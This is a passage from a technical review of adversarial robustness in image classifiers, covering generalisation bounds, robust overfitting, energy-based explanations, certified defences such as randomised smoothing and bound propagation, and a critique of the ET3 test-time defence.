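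Theorists of robust learning also use "energy" in a sense borrowed from statistical physics, as a function of a classifier's weights instead of its inputs. For linear classifiers, this approach gives the exact robust error on new data.

### The parts of a generalisation bound

Linear classifiers with two classes provide a simple example. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, start from a known bound. With probability at least 1 − α over the choice of n training examples, every classifier in a given family satisfies

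robust error on new data ≤ robust training error + 2R + 3√(log(2/α) / 2n)

The training error here also counts examples that the classifier gets right by too small a margin. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit labels chosen by coin flips. If a family can fit random labels, fitting the real ones well is weak evidence that it has learned anything.

The last term is needed for the bound to hold with probability at least 1 − α. With α = 0.05 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it is only 1.8 percentage points, so the bound depends mostly on R. For linear classifiers with a limit on their weights, R is at most the sum of a term that is present even without an attack and a term proportional to the budget ε. Both terms shrink as 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as much data.

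The identity L(x,y) = E(x,y) − E(x) holds for any weights, including random ones, so it can't be used to distinguish a classifier that has learned a general rule from one that has memorised its training images.

### Why robust learning can need more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a model with two classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is yθ plus Gaussian noise, where θ is an unknown vector of length √d. The noise in each of the d coordinates has a standard deviation of up to a constant times d^(1/4). One training example (x, y) is enough for ordinary classification, because the linear classifier with weights w = yx has an error rate of at most 1% with high probability.

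Robust classification takes more. Schmidt and colleagues prove two results for ℓ∞ attacks:

- Averaging yx over n examples gives a robust error of at most 1% once n reaches a constant times ε²√d, for budgets between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼.
- If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, nearly as bad as always giving the same answer.

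A rough calculation explains the rate. At the highest noise level, averaging n examples leaves noise of about d^(1/4)/√n in each weight. This noise dominates when n is small, so the absolute values of the weights add up to about d^(5/4)/√n. An ℓ∞ attack can lower the correct class's score by ε times that sum, while a typical clean score is about d. The attack therefore fails when d > εd^(5/4)/√n, or n > ε²√d. For fixed ε, a hundredfold increase in dimension requires about ten times as many examples.

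The lower bound covers every learning algorithm, so no way of controlling energies could make up for too little data in this model. But how many extra examples robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every feature is either +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. However, rounding each attacked feature back to +1 or −1 undoes the attack, and a single example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar benefit from rounding on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly black or white.

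Sample size may help explain why the robust generalisation gap is large on CIFAR-10. But it cannot explain robust overfitting on its own, because the number of training images does not change during training.

### A PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a classifier with random weights. They compare a distribution Q over the weights, which may depend on the training data, with a distribution P that someone fixed beforehand. Xu and Zhang begin with the following version, which holds with probability at least 1 − α for any fixed β > 0:

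robust loss on new data ≤ robust training loss + KL(Q‖P)/β + βC²/(8n) + log(1/α)/β

Both losses are averages over weights drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures complexity, and is small if training keeps the distribution of weights close to P. C is the largest value the loss can take, n is the number of training examples, and the last term again grows with the confidence required of the bound. Cross-entropy is unbounded, so the bound requires either capping it or making a further assumption about how often it is very large.

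When β is chosen to minimise the bound, the last three terms add up to C√((KL + log(1/α)) / 2n). With a loss capped at 1 and 50,000 training images, this penalty is below 0.1 only if KL + log(1/α) is below 1,000. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so that limit averages less than 0.0001 per weight. Xu and Zhang say earlier bounds of this kind are often loose.

Other PAC-Bayes bounds cover a single network. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, restate one by Xiao and colleagues in which the penalty is roughly proportional to

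(B + ε)√Φ / (γ√n)

B is the maximum length of an input, and γ is the margin by which the network must classify attacked training images correctly. Φ measures the size of the weights, mainly through the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. The full formula also includes the network's depth and width and the confidence level.

The attack budget has little effect on this penalty. The corresponding bound for ordinary error has B in place of B + ε. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 can have a length of up to 55.4, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 makes B + ε only about 1% larger than B. In this theory, a much larger gap under attack must therefore come from larger weights or smaller margins. Jin and colleagues refine the bound by allowing for correlations between weights, and train networks to reduce those correlations.

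Stability bounds instead depend on how much the trained classifier would change if one training example were replaced. If no single example matters much, the classifier cannot have memorised many of them, and its generalisation gap must be small. Xu and Zhang object that most existing theory of robust generalisation, including stability bounds, relies on assumptions that practical training does not satisfy.

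### Following the bound through training

In a paper at the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), Xu and Zhang use a PAC-Bayes bound to explain robust overfitting. They let Q change during training and approximate it by a Gaussian around the current weights. Near those weights, they replace the training loss with a quadratic function.

Gradient descent on small batches is noisy, so the weights fluctuate. Consider one direction in which the loss has curvature λ and the gradient noise has variance v. Once the process has settled, the variance σ² of the weights in that direction satisfies

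λσ² = ηv / [(1 − κ)(2 − ηλ/(1 + κ))]

where η is the learning rate and κ = 0.9 is the momentum. Half of λσ², summed over all directions, is the curvature-weighted variance. It is the average increase in training loss that the fluctuations cause. The formula holds only if λ is below 2(1 + κ)/η, which is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 380 at 0.01.

Xu and Zhang trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using the same learning-rate schedule as Rice and colleagues. They explain the resulting curve as follows:

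1. Until epoch 100, the high learning rate keeps the network in regions of low curvature.
2. The learning rate then drops tenfold, which makes the fluctuations much smaller. The KL term rises, but only logarithmically, so robust test error falls.
3. The lower learning rate lets the network enter regions of higher curvature. By epoch 150, the largest curvatures have risen fourfold and the gradient noise has doubled. The curvature-weighted variance grows again, and so does robust test error.

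They also prove that reaching a low adversarial loss requires high curvature in some directions. In ordinary training, by contrast, the curvature and noise fell almost to zero after the last drop in learning rate. Adversarial weight perturbation kept both low, which fits its smaller robust generalisation gap, but its training loss stayed high.

Curvature matters less in the formula than this account suggests. On the right-hand side, λ appears only in the factor 2 − ηλ/(1 + κ), so λ has little effect when it is far below its limit. Raising λ fourfold, from 10% to 40% of its limit, increases λσ² by half, whereas doubling the gradient noise doubles λσ².

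A more serious difficulty is that the curvature-weighted variance comes from the expansion of the average training loss, not from the terms that separate training loss from loss on new data. During robust overfitting the training loss falls, so the bound can rise only if the KL divergence rises. Yet the part of the KL divergence that Xu and Zhang plot alongside the variance stays roughly constant within each stage. The variance therefore grows during robust overfitting, but the theorem does not derive one from the other. The evidence from the energy gap has the same weakness.

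Xu and Zhang estimate these quantities from at most 20 directions in weight space and leave out several terms of the bound, so their curves show trends but not the bound's value.

### Smooth functions that fit noise

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. According to the law of robustness, a model that fits noisy labels closely must have either many parameters or a large L. In a later version that covers any inputs of bounded size, L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension, however many parameters the model has.

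*Does Order Matter* connects this law to the robust generalisation gap for squared loss. Let u be the average loss that label noise makes unavoidable, and t the training loss on clean inputs. For an ℓ2 budget ε,

robust loss on new data − robust training loss ≥ u − (√t + Lε)²

An attack changes the output by at most Lε, so the robust training loss is at most (√t + Lε)². No predictor can have an average loss below u on new data, so the gap between robust test loss and robust training loss is at least u − (√t + Lε)². If u = 0.25 and t = 0.01, this lower bound is 0.21 when Lε = 0.1 and zero when Lε = 0.4.

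This result is a lower bound on the gap, and it is strongest for smooth functions. Smoothness also limits the energy gap, because if every logit has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, an attack cannot change the marginal energy by more than Lε. A model that has fitted noise smoothly could therefore have small energy changes and still have poor robust generalisation. The theorem does not cover cross-entropy, so this argument is only an analogy for classifiers.

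The paper combines its lower bound with a bound based on Rademacher complexity and finds that L must still grow in proportion to n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so this rate has almost no practical effect. For the subset of functions with a small robust loss, the paper derives another lower bound on L that weakens as ε grows, and presents this as a change in the order of the law. But a limit that applies to every function fitting the noise also applies to any subset of them, so the weaker bound does not make smoother solutions possible.

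### Energies of weights

In the statistical-physics approach, the training data stay fixed and the weights w vary. The Gibbs measure gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to

exp(−β × adversarial training loss of w)

The energy is the training loss, usually with a penalty on large weights. As β increases, the measure concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss.

| | Energy of an input | Energy of the weights |
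|---|---|---|
| What varies | The input, with fixed weights | The weights, with fixed training data |
| Definition | −log Σₖ exp f(x,k) | Adversarial training loss |
| Meaning of low energy | The input is likely under the model | The classifier fits the attacked training data |
| Effect of adding g(x) to every logit | Energy changes | None |

The Gibbs measure also appears in PAC-Bayes theory. The distribution Q that minimises the average training loss plus KL(Q‖P)/β is a Gibbs measure with prior P, proportional to P(w) exp(−β × training loss of w).

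Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, study binary linear classifiers. The inputs are Gaussian, and a fixed "teacher" vector determines the labels, possibly with noise. The number of examples n and the dimension d both go to infinity while n/d stays constant. The worst attack has an exact formula in this setting, so PGD is unnecessary. Tanner and colleagues prove that the trained classifier's robust error depends on a few numbers that solve a small system of equations.

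They split robust error into two parts. Ordinary error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but an attack can flip. The split applies to any classifier, but here both parts can be calculated exactly. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the teacher's. Let r be the largest change an attack can make to the classifier's score, divided by the standard deviation of that score across inputs. Without label noise,

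ordinary error = arccos(c) / π

boundary error = 2 ∫₀ʳ Φ(cz/√(1 − c²)) φ(z) dz

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable.

Some of the boundary error does not reflect a flaw in the classifier, because an attack can push an input across the teacher's own boundary and so change the correct answer. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) therefore defines consistent attacks, which leave the teacher's score unchanged. A consistent ℓ2 attack must be perpendicular to the teacher's weights. When all features have the same variance, this restriction multiplies r by √(1 − c²). The formulas give the following errors for r = 0.5.

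| Cosine c | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Robust error | Robust error, consistent attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 29.5% | 21.9% | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 26.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 38.3% | 38.3% | 0% |

As the classifier approaches the teacher, its ordinary error falls but its boundary error rises, because it correctly classifies more inputs near the boundary. Even a perfect copy of the teacher has a robust error of 38.3%, all of it from attacks that change the correct answer. The last column may understate the problem, since an attack can change the teacher's score without changing the label.

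### What the exact results show and exclude

Using the exact formulas, Tanner and colleagues prove that adversarial training makes almost no difference when data is plentiful and all features are equally robust. When some features are robust and others fragile, protecting the fragile ones more lowers the boundary error but raises the ordinary error, and their sum falls for small attack budgets. Adversarial training can also neutralise attacks along directions unrelated to the label without reducing accuracy.

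Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis to other penalties on the weights. When data are scarce and ℓ∞ attacks are strong, penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values works better than the usual penalty on their squares. As the attack budget grows, the best penalty shifts gradually from squares to absolute values. Simulations in 1,000 dimensions match the formulas.

These results depend on Gaussian inputs, two classes, a convex loss and a linear classifier. They do not cover the features that a deep network learns, and the main theorems describe only the end point of training, not how robust overfitting develops from epoch to epoch. Earlier work on linear models provides an indirect link to that process by relating shorter training to a stronger penalty on the weights. The 2025 paper by Vilucchio and colleagues relaxes one restriction by giving the classifier only transformed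 versions of the underlying variables. In that setting, whether adding parameters helps depends on the type of error and the current number of parameters.

### Could energies of inputs enter a generalisation bound?

Joint energies already appear in bounds based on margins. In terms of energy, the margin of an attacked image x\* with true class y is

margin = min over j ≠ y of E(x\*,j) − E(x\*,y)

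The bound by Xiao and colleagues has a data-dependent term based on the number of attacked training images with a margin below γ. This margin is a difference between joint energies, and the marginal energy does not appear in the bound.

Changes in energy could also replace the loss in the PAC-Bayes bound above, which holds for any bounded quantity that depends on the weights and one example. The penalty in the Delta Energy Regularizer would qualify if its size were capped. Small energy changes on training images would then imply small average changes on new ones, provided the complexity term were small. But that term would still be the same KL divergence, so the substitution would not tighten the bound. Energies would have to reduce or replace the KL divergence to improve on existing theory.

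A deeper obstacle for the marginal energy is that g(x) can be added to every logit without changing the predicted probabilities. Suppose a PAC-Bayes bound on robust error included a penalty for large energy gaps. Converting the logits into log-probabilities would make that penalty zero without changing the robust error or the KL divergence. If the bound also applied to the converted network, the penalty would be unnecessary. The marginal energy could contribute only if the bound fixed the overall level of the logits, for instance by requiring them to average zero.

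Zhang, Huang and Xu include a property of inputs in their generalisation bound without this problem, since the total variation of the loss does not depend on g(x). But their bound does not use the energies of clean and attacked images.

Energy might be more useful in a stability bound, to identify the training images that influence the classifier most. Mirza and colleagues' removal experiments suggest that high-energy images matter more, but they removed thousands of images at a time, whereas stability depends on the effect of replacing one.

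## How does an energy result differ from a certificate of robustness?

An energy result describes inputs that researchers have measured, whereas a certificate covers every change that the threat model allows to one input. A researcher can average the energy gap over thousands of attacked images without learning whether a different attack would succeed on any of them. A certificate rules out such an attack on a single image, but certification lowers accuracy, takes computing time, and doesn't explain why the network is robust.

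### What each kind of claim covers

Claims about robustness differ in the inputs and the perturbations they cover.

| Claim | Inputs covered | Perturbations covered | Consequence for predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under a named attack | The test images | Those the attack tried | This attack fails on this share of the images |
| Average energy gap | The measured images, as a group | One per image | None by itself |
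| Bound on robust error | The data distribution, on average | All in the threat model | Errors on new data stay below a limit, with high probability |
| Certificate | One input | All in the threat model | The prediction for this input does not change |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at the given budget. It can only understate robustness, while accuracy under attack can only overstate it. *LiST* (2026) expresses this as

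certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The definition requires a correct label because a certificate proves only that a prediction is stable. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier can be confidently wrong about an image and still have a certificate for that prediction.

The certified lower bound on robust accuracy sometimes equals the upper bound found by an attack. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) reports a test on 200 CIFAR-10 images with a network trained for certification. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the verifier certified 39.5% of the images, and the network also classified 39.5% correctly under PGD. Its robust accuracy on those images is therefore exactly 39.5%, a figure that an average energy gap could not establish.

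Certificates for single images can also produce a bound over the data distribution. Suppose a developer fixes a network and then tries to certify it on n fresh images. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, with probability at least 1 − α,

robust error on new data ≤ share of images without a correct, certified label + √(log(1/α) / 2n)

With 10,000 images and α = 0.05, the last term is 1.2 percentage points. Bounds based on training data need a measure of the network's flexibility, but this one doesn't, because the fresh images played no part in training. The bound no longer holds if the developer also used those images to choose between networks.

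Some authors use the word "certificate" more broadly. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the average loss on every data distribution within a certain distance of the training data. That bound covers new data only if the true distribution lies within that distance, and it does not certify the prediction for any particular image.

### Certifying with random noise

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that has certificates. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the base classifier gives that answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

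R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

changes the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius R is 0.64.

The formula works because a perturbation δ only moves the centre of the noise. For any base classifier, this shift lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most ‖δ‖/σ. In the example, the leading class still has a probability of at least 0.75 at a distance of 0.3, and its probability stays above one half at any distance below 0.64.

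In practice, p is unknown, so the software estimates a lower limit from samples. For CIFAR-10, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 samples to choose the class and another 10,000 to find a limit that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is below one half, the classifier abstains. Even if all 10,000 samples are assigned the chosen class, the limit is only 0.9993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ. Using 100,000 samples would raise this maximum to about 3.8σ.

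Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, which may still be easy to attack. The original network's high probabilistic robustness becomes a worst-case guarantee only because the smoothed classifier takes a majority vote.

An ℓ2 certificate also gives only a weak guarantee under the ℓ∞ threat model. If a perturbation changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, its ℓ2 norm is 55.4 times that amount. An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of just under 3/255.

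### Certifying by bounding the logits

Bound propagation computes limits on every logit that hold for every perturbation the threat model allows. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP), starts with a range for each pixel value and calculates the resulting ranges layer by layer.

Suppose two pixel values are 0.5 and 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1, so their ranges are [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3]. A unit that computes twice the first value minus three times the second has a range from 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1 to 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, changes this to [0, 0.9]. Repeating these steps through the network gives a range for each logit.

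Now suppose the true logit is at least 2 for every allowed input x′, and the other two logits are at most 0 and −1. The loss is largest when the true logit is as low as possible and the others are as high as possible, so

E(x′,y) − E(x′) ≤ log(1 + e^(0−2) + e^(−1−2)) = 0.17

The difference between the two energies is at most 0.17 for every allowed input. This is below log 2 (0.693), so the true class always has a probability above one half, and the prediction is certified as robust.

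The calculation has to bound the difference between the joint and marginal energies directly. Suppose the true logit lies between 2 and 5, so the joint energy is at most −2, and the marginal energy can be as low as −5.01. Subtracting these separate limits gives a bound of 3.01. This is too loose to prove anything because it uses a true logit of 2 for the joint energy and 5 for the marginal energy, and no single input has both.

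The log 2 test is also stricter than necessary. If the true logit is at least 2 and the other two logits are at most 1.5, the bound on the loss is 0.79, which is above log 2, even though the true class always has the highest logit. Verifiers therefore check the margins directly. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* counts a prediction as certified when the lower bound on the true class's margin over each other class is positive, a test that does not use the marginal energy.

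IBP gives valid bounds, but they can be very loose because it ignores relationships between units. If two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but IBP gives it a range of −1 to 1. These errors build up from layer to layer. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses tighter linear bounds and splits difficult cases into smaller ones, for instance by whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative. The number of cases can grow exponentially.

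### Why measured energies cannot replace bounds

Measuring energies at attacked inputs does not check the other perturbations that the threat model allows. Even if an attacker could only raise or lower each CIFAR-10 pixel value by the full budget, there would be 2^3072 possible perturbations, or about 10^925. A researcher who measured a million of them would still need to show that the others cannot behave differently.

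A limit on how quickly the logits can change supplies such a reason. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the function from the image to the vector of logits, with distances measured in the ℓ2 norm. Brau and colleagues give the certified radius

(largest logit − second-largest logit) / (√2 · L)

With logits (4, 1, 0) and a Lipschitz constant L = 1, the certified radius is 3/√2, or about 2.12. No attack is necessary, because the proof uses only the clean logits and a Lipschitz constant that holds for the whole network. A constant estimated from a sample of images would not be enough.

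Unlike the energy gap, this radius also doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Dividing all the logits by ten generally changes the energy gap without changing any prediction, but it divides both the margin and L by ten, so the radius stays the same.

### A provable energy-based defence

*A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense* (Mirza, D'Orazio and colleagues, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026) uses energy to correct attacked images before classification. Its method, Energy-Guided Test-Time Transformation (ET3), modifies each input image, clean or attacked, by following the gradient towards lower marginal energy while staying within a chosen ℓ2 distance. The existing classifier then labels the result without retraining.

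Lowering the marginal energy does not obviously help, since PGD itself lowers the marginal energy of images under ordinary classifiers. ET3 moves in the direction

−∇E(x) = Σₖ p(k|x) ∇f(x,k)

This step tends to raise each logit in proportion to its probability. On a misclassified image, the wrong class has a higher probability than the true one, so ET3 can correct the label only if the true class's logit responds more strongly to changes in the input.

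The theorem assumes this. It covers a classifier with two logits that are linear functions of the input within a distance ε of x. Let r be the true logit minus the wrong one. Write g and p for the gradient and probability of the true class, and g′ and p′ for those of the wrong class. The remaining conditions are

ε‖g‖ + 2r > 0

p‖g‖ > C · p′‖g′‖, for some C > max(1, e^|r| · ε‖g‖ / (ε‖g‖ + 2r))

According to the theorem, under these conditions one ET3 step of size ε / [p(1 + 1/C)‖g‖] stays within ε of x and ends at a correctly classified input.

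For a misclassified input, the conditions are demanding. If r = −1 and ε‖g‖ = 4, C must be above 5.4. Because the wrong class is then e times as probable as the true one, the true logit's gradient must be almost 15 times as long as the wrong one's.

Adding a function g(x) to every logit changes no prediction, but it can also affect whether a classifier meets the conditions. If the two logits always sum to zero, their gradients have equal length, and no misclassified input can satisfy the conditions. If the logits are log-probabilities, the marginal energy is zero everywhere, so ET3 does not move the image. Two classifiers with identical predictions can therefore get different results from the same defence.

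### An error in the theorem

The theorem is false for some correctly classified inputs. Consider a one-dimensional input t with a true logit of 2 + t and a wrong logit of 4.9t. At t = 0, with ε = 1 and C = 1.5, all the conditions hold:

- The margin r is 2, so ε‖g‖ + 2r is 5, which is positive.
- C must exceed e² / 5 = 1.478, and it does.
- The probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119, so p‖g‖ is 0.881 and C · p′‖g′‖ is 0.876.

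The prescribed step moves the input to t = 0.998, where the logit is 3.00 for the true class and 4.89 for the wrong class, so the defence has turned a correct prediction into an incorrect one.

The proof in the supplement to *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense* uses an inequality that holds only when the wrong class is at least as probable as the true one. The proof therefore works for misclassified inputs, which are the ones that need correcting. For correctly classified inputs, the result holds if we add the condition that the true logit has the longer gradient, because a step along −∇E(x) then always increases the margin.

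Even the corrected theorem would not be a certificate. Its conditions and step size depend on the true label, which a defence does not know when it receives an image. The theorem also applies to one input at a time, so to certify a clean image, a developer would have to prove that the conditions hold for every version of it that an attacker could submit. Mirza and colleagues plotted the gradient ratio for 1,000 ImageNet images and one attacked version of each. Most inputs with a ratio above 1 ended up correctly classified, which supports the mechanism, but the experiment did not test the other possible perturbations of each image.

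The theorem also does not cover the experiments, whose classifiers have many classes and are at best approximately linear near an image. Mirza and colleagues do show that the assumptions hold with high probability for a specially constructed two-layer network on clustered data, but earlier work had already proved that this network is robust without ET3.

### Attackers who know about ET3

Much of ET3's apparent benefit disappears when the attacker knows about the defence. In these informed tests, the attack runs ET3 and uses a simple approximation to pass gradients back through it. The evaluation of image classifiers also includes perturbations designed against the undefended network, and counts an image as correctly classified only if both attacks fail.

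The table below compares the two settings for ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255. LLaVA describes images and answers questions about them, using an image encoder from the model CLIP. TeCoA and FARE are versions of CLIP that were adversarially trained, here with a budget of 4/255. Each LLaVA figure is an average of captioning scores and question-answering accuracy, so it is not a percentage.

| Model | No defence | ET3, uninformed attacker | ET3, informed attacker |
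|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 35.2% | 46.2% | 37.7% |
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 0.9 | 16.7 | 4.5 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 19.7 | 30.9 | 28.6 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 24.1 | 32.8 | 31.0 |

On ImageNet, the gain falls from 11 percentage points to 2.5, or about 25 of the 1,000 test images. The paper's main comparison shows a gain of 2.74 points because its baseline is 34.96%. ET3 keeps more of its benefit in the LLaVA tests when the encoder is already robust, although those tests used only 200 samples.

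Mirza and colleagues also tested CLIP as a classifier on 14 data sets. ET3 raised its average robust accuracy by 8 to 11 points with almost no change in clean accuracy, but only against attackers who did not know about the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) uses the same kind of test and describes it as the common setting for defences of this type. The test is weak because a determined attacker may learn how the defence works. Even the 37.7% against informed attackers is only an upper limit on ET3's true robust accuracy.

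### How a stronger attack broke DiffPure

DiffPure shows how far such an upper limit can fall. It adds noise to an image before classification, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, in the hope of removing any adversarial perturbation as well. A later attack, DiffBreak, greatly reduced its measured robustness. In the ImageNet comparison by Mirza and colleagues, DiffPure with a wide residual network correctly labels 74.22% of clean images but only 12.11% under DiffBreak, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 without purification has an accuracy of 34.96% under AutoAttack.

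Without changing DiffPure, DiffBreak found perturbations that earlier tests had missed. The earlier figures were accurate for those tests but overestimated robustness. Beadini and Masi's energy-based detector similarly failed against an attack designed to account for it.

A better attack cannot overturn a valid certificate, because the proof already covers every perturbation within the threat model. A mistake in the proof or the software could still make a certificate invalid, and an attacker can use a larger perturbation or a different kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover. A smoothing certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, which the developer chooses in advance.

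DiffPure's components could be used in a certified system, since randomised smoothing works with any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by an image classifier. The developer would have to denoise and classify many noisy copies of each input and take a vote, and could claim only the radius that the votes support.

### Certified and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10

Networks with strong certificates are much less accurate than the best networks tested only with attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compares both kinds of network using the same seven-layer architecture. Its method, AD-CERT, trains a student network with two losses. The first makes the student's predictions on attacked images match an adversarially trained teacher's predictions on clean ones. The second is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed with IBP, whereas the PGD loss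 in standard adversarial training is only a lower bound.

The next table combines these results with those of SortNet, a specialised network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the most robust model in Bunzel's leaderboard collection. All budgets are ℓ∞.

| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | AD-CERT student | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% |
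| 2/255 | Its teacher | 88.67% | About 0% | 72.41% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT student | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| 8/255 | Its teacher | 73.55% | About 0% | 41.99% |
| 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | Not given |
| 8/255 | Most robust leaderboard model | 93.6% | Not given | 75.28% |

At 8/255, the best measured accuracy under attack is 35 points above the best certified accuracy. Some of this gap comes from the leaderboard model's much larger network and synthetic training images. SortNet's lead over AD-CERT is consistent with *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders at this budget.

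The teachers' certified accuracy is "about 0%" because, for each teacher, the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image, not because attacks succeed on every image. The 2/255 teacher's true robust accuracy therefore lies between about zero and 72.41%. The student's lies between 65.08% and 68.39%, a much narrower range.

The two measures can also rank methods differently. In a controlled comparison at 2/255, a rival method, CC-DIST, had higher accuracy than AD-CERT under AutoAttack (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). CC-DIST may be more robust, or it may just have more images on which neither the attack nor the verifier succeeds.

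For ℓ2 perturbations, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies in its comparison. Its network is designed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and is built largely from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without stretching it.

| Parameters | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
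|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The largest network comes close to the clean accuracy of the best empirically robust models, but its certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows, reaching 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier reached 75.75% under AutoAttack at a larger ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The difference would probably be larger at equal budgets, because the certified network was evaluated at the smaller one.

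### The price of certification

Comparing students with teachers gives the clearest estimate of how much accuracy is lost, because the two share an architecture. AD-CERT lowers clean accuracy by 9.5 points at 2/255 and 19.9 points at 8/255, but lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by only 4.0 and 5.3 points.

Relying more heavily on the upper bound can reduce the number of certificates, because a very strict bound prevents the network from learning enough. In AD-CERT's Tiny-ImageNet experiments, gradually reducing the weight of the IBP loss raised clean accuracy and, at first, certified accuracy. Below a certain weight, the network became too complex for the verifier, and certified accuracy dropped sharply.

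Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method can handle every large network efficiently. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, α,β-CROWN took about 120 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. The proposed verifier took about 305 seconds and certified slightly more images on average. At those speeds, checking 10,000 images one after another would take about 14 and 35 days respectively. Randomised smoothing needs thousands of classifications for each certificate.

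Lipschitz-bounded networks produce a certificate in the same forward pass that classifies the image. The extra work comes in design and training, because every layer must satisfy the bound. Ordinary attention layers, for instance, have no simple Lipschitz limit, so Hu and colleagues replace them with operations that shift features between neighbouring positions.

### What explanations offer

Researchers can apply an energy-based explanation to networks that no verifier can handle, including adversarially trained ones. They can track the energy gap between clean and attacked images at every epoch because computing it takes only the logits, whereas verifying thousands of images each time would be impractical. The explanation can also suggest changes to training. Mirza and colleagues designed the Delta Energy Regularizer after seeing how energies changed during overfitting, and it reduced robust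 overfitting, although other penalties worked about as well.

Certificates provide little guidance on why a model falls short. A low certified accuracy may mean that successful attacks exist or that the verifier's bounds are loose. Even an exact figure does not explain why robustness carries over poorly to new images. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their network from 64 million to 256 million parameters without extra data, clean accuracy rose by 3.5 points but certified accuracy at 108/255 fell by 2.6. They attribute the fall to robust overfitting on a small data set, and adding synthetic images then raised the larger network's certified accuracy by 11.6 points. The fall in certified accuracy revealed the problem, but the proposed explanation and remedy came from research on generalisation.

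Certified networks could also help test the energy explanation. In a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.42 cannot change any logit by more than 0.42, so the energy gap cannot exceed 0.42 either. If such a network still overfits, large energy gaps are not necessary for overfitting. But its logits may also be small, so a fair test would measure the gap relative to the margins, on both training and test images, as certified accuracy starts to fall.
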